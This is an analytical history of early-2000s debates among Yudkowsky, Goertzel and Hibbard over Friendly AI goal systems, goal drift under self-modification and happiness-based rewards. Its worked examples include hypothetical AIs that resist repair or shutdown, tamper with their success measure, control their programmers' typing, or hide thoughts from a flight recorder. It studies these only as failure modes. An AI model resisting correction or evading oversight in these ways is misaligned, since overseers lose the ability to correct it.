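Some invented numbers show what this does to self-preservation. Let success in helping people be worth 100 and failure 0. If the AI stays switched on, the chance of success is 0.9. If it is off, the chance is 0.2, because people may manage without it. Staying on is then worth

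(0.9 − 0.2) × 100 = 70.

Staying on is worth 70 to the AI only because it lets the AI help. If a spare battery raises the AI's chance of staying on from 0.5 to 1, the battery is worth half of 70, or 35, and that value also comes from helping.

Now suppose the programmers find a fault. If the AI keeps running, its chance of helping falls to 0.3. If it lets them switch it off for repairs, the chance is 0.95. Staying on is now worth

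(0.3 − 0.95) × 100 = −65,

and the spare battery is worth −32.5. The AI doesn't have to overcome a wish to survive, because the value of surviving has changed sign along with the prediction.

The result would be different if the builders, wanting a sturdy machine, had added a second supergoal, staying on, worth 80. Running with the fault would then score 30 + 80 = 110, against 95 for the repair, and the AI would resist being repaired. Yudkowsky therefore told programmers never to promote a subgoal to a supergoal. If they wanted the AI to work on self-improvement rather than help the people nearby, they should give it their actual reason, which is that a more capable Friendly AI will help more people later.

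This arrangement also handles exceptions. The AI values doing what users ask because doing so nearly always leads to Friendliness. In Yudkowsky's example, fulfilling a request from Saddam Hussein may not, and if the AI can see that, it never assigns any value to fulfilling the request.

All of these values rest on the AI's beliefs. If it doesn't believe in the fault, staying on is still worth 70, and it will want to stay on. So Yudkowsky needed to explain why it would take its programmers' word. In his example, the AI thinks a certain action is 90% likely to be Friendly. It expects the programmers to object to 90% of unFriendly actions but to only one Friendly action in 10,000. They object. Out of 100,000 imaginable worlds, the action is unFriendly and they object in 9,000, and the action is Friendly and they object in 9. The chance that the action is unFriendly has therefore risen from 10%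 to

9,000 ÷ (9,000 + 9) ≈ 99.9%.

A one-sentence objection from the programmers makes the AI almost certain that the action is not Friendly, because it expects them to hardly ever object by mistake. If it expected them to object wrongly to one in ten Friendly actions, the same objection would leave it only 50% sure.

The AI believes the programmers are reliable because they told it so. Yudkowsky admitted this was circular but thought it harmless as long as they really are reliable, since the AI can check many of their other statements. But it means the programmers must avoid exaggerating. If only 80% of the statements they call 99% certain turn out to be true, the AI will learn to read "99%" as 80%. If it catches them in a deliberate lie about something basic, it may have to doubt nearly everything they told it, including what Friendliness is.

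### Goals that can be mistaken

A single supergoal doesn't help if it is the wrong one. Yudkowsky imagined an AI with three supergoals whose programmers want to delete the third. The AI refuses because the deletion would be a loss by its present goals, which is the reason Bostrom later gave. Yudkowsky treated this resistance as a design fault that could be fixed.

Yudkowsky modeled his remedy on the way subgoals work. A driver who believes a road leads to the airport will give up that belief if a map contradicts it, because she wants to reach the airport. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be as willing to correct its supergoal, treating it as its best description so far of something it might have misdescribed. He called this "external reference semantics", meaning that the word "Friendliness" refers to something outside the AI's description of it.

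An AI's behavior depends heavily on how it frames its task. If the task is to achieve whatever it has stored under the label "Friendliness", it can store something easier there and succeed at once. This is a form of wireheading, in which a system tampers with its measure of success instead of doing its task. If the task is to achieve what a particular description says, the AI has no reason to cheat, but it will resist improvements to the description. If the task is to achieve what the description is meant to describe, the AI gains nothing by swapping the description, and evidence that the description is wrong becomes useful to it.

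If a plan has a 90% chance of fitting the AI's description of Friendliness, and that description has a 90% chance of being right, the plan has an 81% chance of being Friendly. Doubt about the description usually doesn't change what the AI does, because it lowers every plan's score by the same proportion. It matters when a plan would stop the AI from learning more, for instance by cutting off the programmers' keyboard. A later AI that has resolved this doubt will act better, so the present one has a reason to keep the keyboard connected.

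Yudkowsky illustrated the stages with four short comic scenes. In the first, a programmer tells an AI to love its mommy and daddy, and it sets out to turn the universe into copies of the programmer. In the second, the AI's deeper goal is for the programmer to be satisfied with its goals, so it proposes to rewire his brain. The third AI accepts the correction, but it has already converted the Midwest while they were talking. The fourth has learned to ask first, because a ten-second delay does much less harm than wrongly obliterating the Midwest. An AI that accepts correction thus also needs to check before doing anything irreversible.

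Yudkowsky also saw that a designer could attach a "probability" to each supergoal, let the programmers' typing raise or lower it, and wrongly believe that these numbers were real probabilities. If the typing itself makes a goal right, the numbers are only adjustable weights, and the AI will have a reason to control the typing. The programmers' words have to be evidence about something else, and the designer has to specify what that is.

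### Where the programmers' answers come from

Yudkowsky answered that the AI should learn the causes of people's moral judgements, which he called "shapers", as well as the judgements themselves. If someone proposed that the wishes of people whose surnames begin with P should count for half, most of us would reject the idea immediately, partly because we believe people are morally equal and partly because we expect a reason for treating anyone differently. An AI that had learned these shapers could guess that we would reject the proposal, while one that had memorised only our past judgements might not be able to.

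Shapers also let the AI correct its teachers. Yudkowsky imagined a planet where people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on. A programmer there who values human life might tell the AI that cars should keep right, believing this prevents accidents. If keeping left in fact prevents more accidents, the AI should retain his concern for life, drop his mistaken belief and have cars keep left.

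Sometimes people feel sure that something is wrong without knowing quite why. The AI then records an "anchor", a pointer to whatever was going on in the person's mind when they made the judgement. If the reason they gave turns out to be bad, the AI doesn't immediately discard the judgement. It assumes there may be a better reason and looks for it by questioning the person or, much later, by scanning their brain. Yudkowsky warned that an anchor in favour of something could also lead the AI to adopt any convenient argument for it, as people do when they rationalise.

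These methods can repair the AI's goals, but its builders may have made a mistake in the machinery that does the repairing. Yudkowsky called the mechanism meant to deal with such mistakes "causal validity semantics." The AI views itself as the physical result of a chain of causes, including what the programmers intended, what they typed, and perhaps a burst of radiation that flipped a bit in memory. It then asks which of these causes should have determined its goals. According to the Alignment Forum summary of the document, the simplest lesson for the AI is a programmer correcting his own spelling mistake, which affected the AI although nobody meant it to. In a message to SL4 on 23 June 2002, Yudkowsky described the intended result as an AI that could notice a flaw in its own construction and say, "Hey, you should have built me this way."

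The same message contains an invented conversation between a programmer and an AI called Aileen. The programmer explains that when an AI's plans horrify its makers, the AI has probably gone wrong, even if its own reasoning tells it otherwise. Aileen objects that if its foundations were wrong, they would override this advice too. The programmer replies that deferring to mistaken programmers is probably a recoverable error, while defying programmers who are right may not be. Aileen can accept this argument because it makes sense within its own way of thinking. Aileen also concludes, and the programmer agrees, that if the programmers start contradicting their earlier advice about mistakes to get their way, they are more likely to be the ones in the wrong.

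Aileen asks whether the rule holds indefinitely, and the programmer says it doesn't. The AI should defer while it is less intelligent than people or not much more so, and for a little longer than seems necessary. In a message six days earlier, Yudkowsky had said the programmers should stop requiring deference when the AI's judgement of morality, of its own architecture and of what counts as a sound standard all seem to them better than any human's. But people would be certifying a judgement better than their own, and an AI with a subtle flaw might look just as impressive to them. They would then have given up their means of correcting the AI when a mistake could do the most harm.

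### The same AI from any team

In his message of 17 June, Yudkowsky replied to a reader named Anand, who had sent a list of questions about *Creating Friendly AI*. People often read it as being about how to stop AIs from turning on us. Yudkowsky wrote that it gave some answers to that, but that he had meant it to answer another question: "How can you make sure that it doesn't matter who the programmers are?" He proposed that a team should follow only a method it would be comfortable seeing a different team follow, and that the method should lead both teams to the same good AI whatever they believed at the start. He somewhat tentatively called this the Law of Programmer Symmetry.

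He gave two reasons for it. First, a seed AI might last forever, or make choices whose effects do, so if small differences in its makers' characters could change the outcome, any imperfection in them could be a permanent loss for everyone. Second, the programmers would be acting on humanity's behalf, and he thought that imposing their own morality on the AI would amount to stealing the future from everyone else.

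The AI was meant to move from its programmers' morality to that of humanity in general by breaking their moral judgements into components. Yudkowsky compared a person's judgements to molecules, each with an individual signature, and the emotions behind them to atoms that all humans share. If the AI found that pleasure in helping others was one of these shared emotions, and that its strength varied from person to person, it could try replacing the programmer's own level with the average or the maximum and see whether the programmers recognised the result as a better version of what they were aiming at. If they did, the AI would have begun to rely on something less personal than their opinions.

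There is a reasonable argument that such shared parts exist. Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, took it from the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. If an eye needed five independent genes, each found in 20% of people, only one person in 3,125 would be born with all five, so a partly assembled eye would be almost useless to the population. Complex organs therefore tend to be universal within a species, and complex mental machinery should be too. When Anand asked for evidence about moral thinking specifically, Yudkowsky pointed to this general argument and claimed only that *some* set of shared characteristics exists.

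But shared machinery doesn't guarantee shared conclusions. People with the same emotions disagree about which of them to trust, and choosing the maximum setting for altruism over the average is itself a moral decision. In the conversation with Aileen, Aileen asks what it should do if every human becomes selfish as their intelligence increases. The programmer says that it should value all six billion living people equally at a minimum, and probably future people as well. When Aileen points out that this might mean defying a conclusion that all the enhanced humans share, he says, very tentatively, that it should. He relies on his own morality when the shared one fails, and a team with other convictions could have told its AI the opposite.

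Yudkowsky had seen part of this difficulty. If many moralities were equally good and none was best, he wrote, the AI should adopt a typical one, whatever its programmers' views. That would treat the teams fairly, but it would no longer ensure that they all got the same AI. A team would also have to want programmer symmetry. Hibbard expected corporations and governments to set the values of powerful systems, and he looked to regulation instead.

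### The mind around the goals

A goal system needs a mind that can understand the goals. *Creating Friendly AI* took its model of that mind from a companion document, *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (2001), and *Levels of Organization*, written for Goertzel and Pennachin's collection, set out a theory of it. Yudkowsky divided general intelligence into five levels, each built on the one before: code, sensory modalities, concepts, thoughts and deliberation. Code implements the sensory modalities, which turn raw data into perceptions. The mind abstracts concepts from these perceptions, combines concepts into thoughts, and deliberates through sequences of thoughts. An AI's senses need not resemble ours. Yudkowsky suggested a sensory modality for computer code, which would let a seed AI perceive a program's structure as directly as we see a chair.

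The diagrams in *Creating Friendly AI* show "Friendliness" as a box with arrows running into it, but Yudkowsky warned that the box relates to the AI's thoughts roughly as a flowchart relates to a programmer's mind. On the theory of levels, Friendliness would be a concept that the AI builds up from experience, so typing "be Friendly" into a machine without the relevant concepts would achieve nothing. A machine that perceived human distress poorly, for example, would form a poor concept of harm and pursue its supergoal based on that concept.

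*Levels of Organization* also attacks what Yudkowsky called "physics envy", the hope that one simple principle will explain intelligence. Knowing that a bicycle is made of atoms doesn't tell anyone how to arrange them. He thought earlier researchers had focused on one feature of the mind after another, such as logic or parallel processing, and left out most of the rest. He compared a mind to a body, which stops working if it loses its heart. He expected a successful project to begin with a crude version of every necessary part, making "a complete but imbecilic mind", and then improve it.

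The theory is somewhat at odds with the goal system it was meant to accommodate. Yudkowsky argued that intelligence needs many specialised, interdependent parts, and he warned designers against tidying up what evolution had produced. Yet he wanted all of an AI's goals to derive their value from a single source. He argued that people are too ready to make excuses for messy goals, and that a real system could depart from the ideal as long as the AI regarded the ideal as correct and kept repairing itself towards it. Neither document could show whether an AI made of so many interacting parts would do this.

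### How much of it anyone could build

The "flight recorder" was one part that was fairly close to ordinary engineering. It would log every input to the AI, with exact timing, on storage that nobody could alter. If the hardware always behaved identically on identical inputs, the programmers could then reconstruct the AI's state at any past moment and search for the moment it first decided to hide something from them. Yudkowsky thought this would work but expected only very rich projects to afford it. As a cheaper substitute, he suggested having the AI help build a subsystem that writes readable summaries of the AI's thoughts.

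The core of the design was much further from being buildable. Programming external reference, for instance, required a machine that already had usable concepts of a programmer, an intention and a mistake, and in 2001 nobody knew how to make one. Yudkowsky said that he had pulled the probabilities in his diagrams "out of a hat". He also doubted that an AI could handle shapers until it was highly intelligent, and said that in the worst case they might still be basically useless when a hard takeoff first became possible. *Creating Friendly AI* is best read as a list of requirements, with arguments for why each is necessary, for whoever eventually built an AI capable of meeting them.

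Yudkowsky nevertheless expected Friendliness to take little effort compared with building the AI itself, according to the Alignment Forum summary. In June 2002 he felt "tentatively ready" to call the design structurally inescapable, because anything he could imagine going wrong should be visible to the AI as wrong. This is a weak test, since it covers only the failures he could imagine, and he had no running program that might have revealed others. He had written the document partly so that somebody could continue the work if a truck hit him, and he hoped readers would finish it knowing how to build a Friendly AI. He later rejected his early plans for AI.

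### Would the inserted goals be the first to go?

Blake, Stahl and Fairweather, in *Robot Ethics*, argued some years later that the whole approach would fail because an AI that can change its own program may pursue some of its goals by changing others. If the AI is truly alien to us, an inserted directive such as sympathy for humanity will clash with many of its values, and the inserted goals are likely to be the first it removes. They proposed building AIs with a nature like ours and treating them as social equals, so that an ethics like ours would follow from that nature. They conceded that this would not guarantee good behaviour.

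The best reply is that Yudkowsky's design contains nothing for the directive to clash with. Blake and colleagues pictured an AI that already has its own values when someone adds Friendliness to them. But if Friendliness is the only supergoal, the AI judges every proposed change to itself by whether it will lead to more Friendliness, and deleting Friendliness fails that test about as badly as any change could. The AI would need some other source of value to want the deletion, and its builders were supposed not to give it one.

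Their remedy has its own problems, which Yudkowsky had discussed in 2001. A nature like ours would include selfishness, which many other instincts limit in people. He doubted that even the best evolutionary psychologists understood those instincts well enough to copy them. Treating the AI as an equal works while it is roughly as strong as we are, because both sides have reasons to cooperate. Once it is far stronger, those reasons disappear, and only a loyalty that no longer depends on getting anything back would protect us. Somebody would have to build that loyalty deliberately, and he did not see why that would be easier than building unconditional Friendliness.

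The remaining part of the objection is the suspicion that a working AI would have a "nature" after all. A mind with senses, learned concepts and habits of thought may acquire tendencies that nobody derived from its supergoal. If those tendencies influence how it interprets Friendliness, or how carefully it checks changes to its own code, its goals could shift without it deciding to drop them. Goertzel was already raising a similar worry in 2002, with a particular system in mind.

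## Novamente and the dispute over whether goals survive self-modification

Yudkowsky had asked Goertzel to explain Novamente's goal system. Goertzel found it hard to describe on its own, but on 8 March 2002 he sent SL4 a rough draft of the relevant section of his book. In *Novamente goal system*, Goertzel (2002) called Yudkowsky's concern about uncontrollable AI very reasonable but doubted that making Friendliness the chief goal would keep it in place.

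### A goal as a node in a network

Novamente stores its knowledge in a large network of linked nodes, and its goals are nodes too. Its design ranks no goal above the others, but Goertzel thought his team could get much the same effect as Yudkowsky's single supergoal by adjusting the settings. They would constantly feed activation (roughly, influence over what the system does next) to a node named MaximizeFriendliness and encourage the system to link its other goals to that node as subgoals. Novamente would then pursue Friendliness avidly and keep trying to treat its other goals as ways of achieving it.

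As Goertzel said, Novamente's goal system only approximately resembles Yudkowsky's design. In Yudkowsky's design, a subgoal becomes worthless as soon as the AI stops expecting it to help. In Novamente, a goal is a node with its own activation, so it can presumably keep influencing the system after its link to Friendliness has weakened. The priority of Friendliness therefore depends on settings and learned links that a self-modifying system can change.

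### How the goal could drift

Goertzel saw a weak point in Yudkowsky's argument that an AI whose chief goal is Friendliness will preserve that goal as it modifies itself. The AI might make a small mistake while rewriting itself and become slightly worse at judging what is Friendly. It would then plan its next modification with this poorer judgement, so it may not notice the damage and may add to it. Goertzel thought such a mistake was almost inevitable at some point and asked how likely these mistakes were to compound.

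An AI's goals can change even if it protects them in the way Bostrom and Omohundro described, because it can refuse only the changes that it recognises as harmful. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) gave the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. They concluded that most goals should be stable as long as the AI can correctly predict the results of modifying itself. Goertzel was worried about an AI that predicts those results wrongly and accepts a change that alters its goals.

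He also thought the AI's idea of Friendliness could change without anything the AI would count as a mistake. In Novamente, a concept's meaning consists of its relations to other concepts, and a major self-modification alters many nodes and links. The Friendliness node might therefore look the same afterwards but mean something different. For example, the system might recognise unFriendly acts partly by the distress they cause, and recognise distress from faces and voices. It then redesigns its hearing to save memory, and the new version no longer picks up a tremor in a quiet voice. The Friendliness node is unchanged and the system runs more efficiently, but it now classifies some frightened people as content.

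An obvious remedy is to give the AI a further goal of never letting its concept of Friendliness change much. Goertzel doubted that even a superhumanly intelligent Novamente could keep the concept's full meaning fixed while rebuilding everything it depends on. Novamente might eventually find a way, but the concept might already have drifted by then.

Goertzel (2008) returned to the problem in *On the Preservation of Goals in Self-Modifying AI Systems*, calling it "goal drift", and a commenter raised a different objection to the remedy. The commenter argued that any second goal the AI has to trade off against helpfulness will make it somewhat less helpful, if only because the AI will use resources to defend its goals. On this view, an AI that wants to be helpful already has a reason to be wary of drift and can judge how much effort to put into preventing it.

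Keeping a goal's meaning fixed would probably be the wrong aim. People's concepts change as they learn, often for the better. A doctor who discovers that dirty hands spread infection understands harm better. Yudkowsky's design relied on the AI refining its idea of Friendliness in this way. So even if Goertzel is right that the meaning will change, it doesn't follow that the AI will become dangerous. That would require the changes to tend towards the worse, or at least to go uncorrected.

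Yudkowsky had also considered how fragile goals might be. In 1999 he wanted to spread an AI's goals through its knowledge base, instead of concentrating them in a few symbols, so that they would reassemble themselves if the architecture changed. He expected this to make the goals robust, whereas Goertzel thought much the same feature would let a goal's meaning shift. In September 2000 Yudkowsky described another danger. Most everyday decisions, like the best move in a chess game, are the same whether the agent is ultimately friendly or hostile. An AI would therefore learn a great deal about its subgoals and very little about Friendliness, which might remain "crystalline and brittle".

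### Small risks, repeated

Neither man put numbers on the danger, but some invented ones show what it depends on. Suppose each self-modification has a probability *p* of ruining the AI's goals, and the modifications are independent of one another. The chance that the goals survive *n* modifications is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote of an AI that might have to make a million code changes in a row without a catastrophe. If *p* is one in a million, the chance of surviving a million changes is

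(1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 37%.

If *p* is one in a billion, it is about 99.9%. Watching an early system would hardly help tell these cases apart, because a thousand changes would almost certainly cause no trouble in either.

This formula leaves out error correction. Suppose one modification in a thousand contains a serious mistake, which does harm only if two checks both miss it, and each check misses one mistake in a thousand. If the checks fail independently, the chance that a given modification does harm is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹, and the goals have a 99.9% chance of surviving a million modifications. But if both checks rely on the same flawed idea of Friendliness, they may miss the same mistakes. The second check then adds nothing, the chance of harm per modification rises to one in a million, and the goals' chance of surviving a million modifications falls to 37%.

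According to the Alignment Forum summary of *Creating Friendly AI*, an AI needs "layered mistake detection" to recognise its own errors. The example suggests that the layers must also fail for different reasons. Goertzel's argument gives some reason to doubt that they would, because every check of whether a change is Friendly has to use the AI's current concept of Friendliness.

Dependence between errors can also make an AI safer. Suppose an AI uses one method to approve all its changes, and the method has a one-in-a-million chance of being unsound. If it is unsound, the first change ruins the AI's goals; otherwise no change harms them. Overall, the goals have a 99.9999% chance of surviving a million changes, although the risk of any single change is still one in a million. If the risk per change is one in a billion, the way errors are related matters much less, because the total risk over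 a million changes is at most one in a thousand.

Yudkowsky and colleagues hoped that people could obtain strong guarantees about an AI's motivations, including how it rewrites itself, because a computer chip executes code almost perfectly predictably. They thought this might be possible even if nobody could guarantee what the AI's actions would achieve in the outside world. It is less clear that such a guarantee would cover a concept learned from experience, because the concept's meaning can change while the code that handles it stays the same.

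Goals can also go wrong by degrees, which was closer to what Goertzel had in mind. Let *x* be the distance between the AI's idea of Friendliness and a good one, on a scale where the AI becomes dangerous at *x* = 1. Suppose each modification multiplies the existing distance by *c* and adds a new error *e*:

*x*(new) = *c* × *x*(old) + *e*.

If an AI starts with a single error of 0.001 and poor judgement increases the distance by only 0.01% with each modification (*c* = 1.0001), the AI becomes dangerous after about 69,000 modifications, even without new errors. If each modification instead repairs 1% of the existing distance (*c* = 0.99), the AI can add a new error of 0.001 every time, always in the same direction, and the distance will never exceed 0.1. The outcome depends much more on whether the AI corrects or compounds old errors than on how large each error is.

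### What the AI would correct itself towards

In a discussion of "supergoal stability", Goertzel compared goal systems to the weather. He said that informal arguments about the stability of weather systems were popular until Edward Lorenz's work on chaos became well known in the 1970s. He suspected that the real study of goal stability would begin only when people could experiment with AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees. Yudkowsky believed that a well-designed mind would correct drift in its goals. On 3 May 2002 he replied that a Friendly AI is an intelligent being that makes choices. He argued that anyone who saw its self-improvement as random drift would overlook "the forces that make it more than random drift", and so could not build a Friendly AI.

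The two descriptions are compatible. A heated room is a physical system whose temperature could drift, but a thermostat keeps it warm by responding when it gets cold. Yudkowsky was right that a goal system might contain something that corrects errors. But he still had to show that it would correct them in the right direction, since a thermostat with a faulty thermometer will hold a room steadily at the wrong temperature.

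The AI therefore needs a reference that does not drift with everything else. Yudkowsky looked for one in the programmers' intentions and the causes of their moral judgements. Goertzel thought that constant contact with Friendly humans might be the only way to keep an evolving Novamente's idea of Friendliness acceptable to people. People who often talk to each other tend to keep the same definitions, which he considered a key part of culture. He added that he could not demonstrate that such contact would work.

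Human company might not do much to keep an AI's goals stable during a hard takeoff. An AI that made a million changes to itself in a day would make more than eleven every second, far too many for anyone to comment on. A persuasive AI might also stay in agreement with its human friends because it had won them over to its own idea of Friendliness.

More than two decades later, Goertzel (2024) tried to describe the correcting force mathematically in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*. He proposed giving AIs metagoals, which are goals for managing their other goals. He rejected the simpler idea of making part of the program unchangeable, because the adaptable parts would often bypass it and the AI might persuade or bribe someone to change it.

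Some of Goertzel's metagoals rely on the contraction mapping theorem. The theorem concerns processes that leave any two points at most *c* times as far apart as before, where *c* is a constant less than 1. Under fairly mild conditions, repeating such a process leads toward the same final point from every starting point, and the process leaves that point unchanged. Goertzel applied this idea to probabilities over the possible states of an AI. If self-modification works in this way, the AI's goals will stabilize.

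But the goals need not settle near where they started. Under the theorem, two AIs with very different initial goals would end up with the same ones, because the result depends only on the process of self-modification. That would be welcome if the process led to good goals and disastrous if it led to bad ones. This convergence resembles Yudkowsky's hope that every team would end up with the same Friendly AI. Goertzel only sketched his proofs and did not expect anyone to solve the problem fully in a general and realistic way.

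### The dual network

In his May 2002 essay "Thoughts on AI Morality", Goertzel objected more specifically to putting Friendliness at the top of an AI's goal system. He distinguished basic values from the derived values that people use to apply them. Nearly all humans value human life, for example, but they disagree about whether this makes capital punishment wrong.

Goertzel believed that minds tend to organise themselves as a "dual network", which combines a hierarchy with a heterarchy, a web of relations in which no element ranks above the rest. Concepts become more abstract towards the top of the hierarchy, and, roughly speaking, the part of the mind that handles an abstract concept has considerable control over the parts that handle more specific cases of it. He had been developing this picture since the early 1990s, and in *From Complexity to Creativity* (Goertzel 1997) he called his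 wider theory of the mind as a complex system the "psynet model".

By this theory, Yudkowsky's hierarchy was upside down. He had put "be good to humans", a fairly concrete value, at the top and derived more general values from it. Goertzel thought the dual network was an attractor, a form that complex systems tend to settle into. An AI with Friendliness at the top would therefore probably reorganise itself into a dual network as it modified itself, and its values would almost certainly undergo a total upheaval in the process. He also thought Friendliness to humans would be an unnatural basic value for a radically nonhuman mind. If an AI's basic value was life in general, valuing human life might be only a derived rule for it, much as valuing cows is for people.

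He therefore proposed starting with what he called Easy values, which programmers can define mathematically, such as diversity, the creation of new patterns and the system's own health. Novamente's simplest goal was to increase the satisfaction of its PleasureNode. His team wired this node to respond when the system created new patterns, knew a diverse set of them, or preserved old ones that had been useful.

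Hard values, such as life and the happiness of others, depend on concepts that a young AI doesn't have. Programmers cannot connect these concepts to the PleasureNode until the AI has learned them, and by then its mind may be too complicated to adjust safely. Goertzel instead expected teachers to instill the Hard values by increasing the system's pleasure in the presence of living beings and happy people.

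The problem with this plan is that the values Goertzel thought most likely to last have the least to do with people. He thought the Easy values would drift least, that the Hard ones had "at least a prayer of survival", and that narrower rules such as being good to humans were the most likely to drift. If he was right, an AI could keep valuing new patterns through every modification and still devote itself entirely to mathematics or astronomy. A very general value may last partly because it is compatible with so many outcomes, but for the same reason it does little to protect anyone in particular.

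Goertzel (2004) made a similar proposal in *ethics, joyous growth, etc*. He now called Friendly AI a reasonably good ethical system, but thought an AI would keep it stable only if it was also grounded in a more abstract "Principle of Joyous Growth", which favours positive experiences for sentient minds and growth throughout the world. He acknowledged that this principle was not very compatible with preserving the present human way of life. On the face of it, an AI could satisfy the principle by replacing people with happier minds that grow faster.

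The 2002 essay also contains a rare piece of evidence from running software. Goertzel agreed with Yudkowsky that in theory an AI might not need self-preservation as a basic value. But Goertzel's team found, in experiments with early prototypes, that it had to give the systems the goal of keeping themselves healthy. A simple program has to treat running out of memory as immediately bad, because it cannot infer that a crash would eventually be bad for someone else.

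This is the kind of additional supergoal that Yudkowsky had warned against. Goertzel suggested that his team might remove it once the system was more developed, but by then the system might be intelligent enough to have a reason to object.

### Yudkowsky's reply about categories

On 6 May, Yudkowsky (2002) replied in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality* that Goertzel had confused the structure of categories with the structure of events. Categories run from abstract to concrete, as from furniture to chair to kitchen chair. Subgoals are linked to goals by cause and effect, so a subgoal can be more abstract than the goal it serves, as when a couple tries to increase their wealth in order to buy a particular house.

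Goertzel's plan for Novamente is an example of the mix-up between control and abstraction. He wanted to mark the subgoals of Friendliness with inheritance links, which normally mean that one thing is a kind of another. That may suit a subgoal such as comforting someone, but charging a battery to help someone tomorrow is a subgoal of Friendliness without being a kind of it. Goertzel could have answered that control and abstraction do correspond in working minds, as the dual network theory implies. But this is an empirical claim, and he would have needed evidence that it holds for goals as well as concepts.

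Yudkowsky added that goals tend to centre on "basic-level categories", which are neither very abstract nor very concrete. These tend to be the most abstract categories for which people can form a specific mental image and use the same movements with every member. "Chair" is a basic-level category, but "furniture" is not, because people can't picture furniture in general and have no standard way of using it. He thought humans often find it easy to think about Friendliness at this level, and that an AI might come to do so as it developed, partly with its programmers' help.

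Yudkowsky saw no great difficulty in keeping the central ideas stable, even if they remained highly abstract, as long as the AI got feedback from experience and the ideas had known connections to things it could perceive and act on. The feedback might come only from a programmer pressing a yes/no button.

His reply seriously weakens the claim that Friendliness is too concrete to last as a supergoal, but it doesn't show that Friendliness will last. Which categories are basic-level depends on a creature's senses and movements, and a seed AI can redesign both. A category it finds natural today may be awkward after the next upgrade, and Goertzel's point about concepts defined by their relations would then apply again. The need for feedback is also a problem, because both men worried about an AI that people could no longer control. The button helps only while someone is there to press it and the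 AI still treats the answer as evidence about Friendliness.

### What the exchange settled

The exchange did not settle how likely goals are to drift. Goertzel had admitted that nobody had a framework for estimating the probabilities, and he called the dual network "merely an hypothesis", pieced together intuitively from several disciplines. He claimed only that his objections were at least as well founded as Yudkowsky's arguments. He thought nobody knew whether an AI would keep its values after repeatedly revising itself.

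Experiments with Novamente could not yet have settled whether goals survive self-modification. The system had no way to recognise human happiness, and Goertzel's team had put off work on its perception for at least a couple of years. Goertzel wanted to wait for experiments on moderately intelligent systems, consistent with his broader argument for learning by building.

His argument about faulty judgement was still an advance on the general claim that an AI will protect its goals. By asking what Friendliness would consist of inside Novamente, he found a way for an AI to lose a goal while trying to keep it. The argument applies to any system that learns its concepts and then uses them to judge changes to itself. It is a better objection to Yudkowsky's design than the one based on the dual network, because it does not depend on a disputed theory of how minds organise themselves.

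By 2008 both men had changed their views. In 2002 Goertzel had thought an AI was extremely likely to lose Friendliness. He now thought important human goals might plausibly survive repeated self-modification. He based this view on mathematics that he stressed proved nothing, and he still considered it unresolved how severe goal drift would be in practice.

In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), Yudkowsky described an unFriendly AI as the default result of a hard takeoff. In his account, researchers with shallow insights build an AI that improves itself haphazardly, and its values may drift. Once it can guarantee its own improvements, its values freeze forever. Goertzel had similarly warned in 2002 that an AI might learn to preserve its idea of Friendliness only after the idea had drifted. Yudkowsky still hoped that people could avoid this by building the AI with deep insight from the start.

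## The dispute over machines rewarded for human happiness

Bill Hibbard's proposal for safe AI specified a reward but left the learning program open, so nobody could test it against a particular design the way Goertzel could test Yudkowsky's ideas about stable goals. Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about the proposal from late 2002 to 2006, and much of the argument was about how anyone could refute a proposal that covers so many possible systems.

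### A reward instead of laws

Hibbard's *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) began with the novelist Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics, which forbid robots to harm people. Hibbard thought such laws would always be ambiguous, and he worried about a "super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". He preferred to control what the machine wants. Its builders would use reinforcement learning to make unconditional love for all humans its main emotion.

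Hibbard proposed that designers start with fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire the result into a much more intelligent machine as its source of reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are unhappy. This machine would also learn to predict people's future happiness and be rewarded according to its predictions. Hibbard wanted it to have no values that served its own interests.

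He noticed one danger himself. A machine that maximises average happiness might gain by causing the deaths of unhappy people. Suppose happiness runs from −10 to 10, nine people are at 8 and a tenth is at −2. The average is 7, and killing the tenth person raises it to 8. In 2001 Hibbard answered with a comparison: the machine should resemble a mother, who values each child and puts her energy where it is needed. In June 2006 Hibbard suggested a rule, which was to count the dead as being as unhappy as possible. After the killing, the average is then

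(9 × 8 − 10) ÷ 10 = 6.2,

so the machine has no reason to kill. This danger doesn't depend on which program does the learning. It follows from the stated reward and some arithmetic, so Hibbard could deal with it by changing the reward.

### The exchange of May 2003

On 9 May 2003 Hibbard sent the AGI and SL4 lists his critique of SIAI's guidelines on Friendly AI. He accused SIAI of neglecting politics and complained that the guidelines relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without giving a rigorous standard for them. He argued that this left the programmers or the AI to decide what the words meant, so a wealthy organisation could choose meanings that suited it. In his view, the definition of Friendliness in *Creating Friendly AI* was no help at the start, because only a superintelligence would know enough about people's minds to apply it.

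Hibbard also thought SIAI's model of intelligence was insufficient. The model relied on Bayesian reasoning, in which a mind revises its beliefs by the rules of probability. Hibbard thought reasoning had to develop from sensory experience and reinforcement learning.

Yudkowsky replied on 10 May. He admitted that *Creating Friendly AI* was incomplete and agreed that this was alarming. He wrote that a finished theory would describe everything in terms of things that physically exist, information available to the AI's senses, and computations the AI knows how to perform. But he thought that reinforcement emerges from Bayesian reasoning, and that Hibbard had this relation backwards.

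Yudkowsky feared accidents much more than selfish owners. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI chosen values could give it fair ones, and that people without that knowledge were only fighting over "who gets to commit suicide". This argument doesn't rule out selfish owners, because someone able to build a fair AI may not want to. Yudkowsky found it hard to believe that anyone with the necessary understanding would misuse it, but that is a guess about people's character.

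The next day Hibbard argued that builders should make an AI safe by controlling its values. They could also make its learning and reasoning accurate, but should otherwise leave its thoughts alone. The initial values should be simple measures of human happiness, which the AI would elaborate as it learned. He compared the AI to a baby, who at first responds to warmth, milk and smiles and later comes to value its mother in many other ways.

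On 26 May Hibbard added that existing or near-future software could recognise emotions in faces and voices. His values, unlike "universal altruism", were therefore defined by something a machine can sense. This was an advantage over SIAI's guidelines, but it also made his proposal easier to attack, because a critic could now ask what else would trigger the same software.

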